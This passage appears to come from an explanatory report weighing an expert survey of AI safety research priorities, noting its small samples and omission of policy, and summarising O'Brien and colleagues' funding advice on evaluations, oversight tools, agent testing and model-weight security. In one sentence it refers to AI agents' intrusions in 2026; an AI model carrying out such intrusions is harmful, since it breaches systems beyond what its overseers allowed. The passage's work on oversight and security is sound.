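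The exact scores deserve little weight. About 10% of the people invited took part, and they rated only the areas they knew, so enthusiasts may have rated their own fields. Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to third place. The survey also left out policy, so it doesn't show how security compares with chip controls or a slowdown. All three surveys came before the AI agents' intrusions of 2026, which may have changed some experts' minds.

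O'Brien and colleagues recommend different priorities for different budgets. They advise funders with less than $10 million to spend it within two years on independent evaluations, tools for overseeing AI systems, and tests of how agents interact. For larger sums over two to five years, they recommend coordinated security programmes, including work on supply chains and confidential computing. A small foundation could follow this advice and spend nothing on protecting model weights. A frontier developer or a government would have a much weaker excuse for spending nothing, because it is among the few that can afford the larger programmes.
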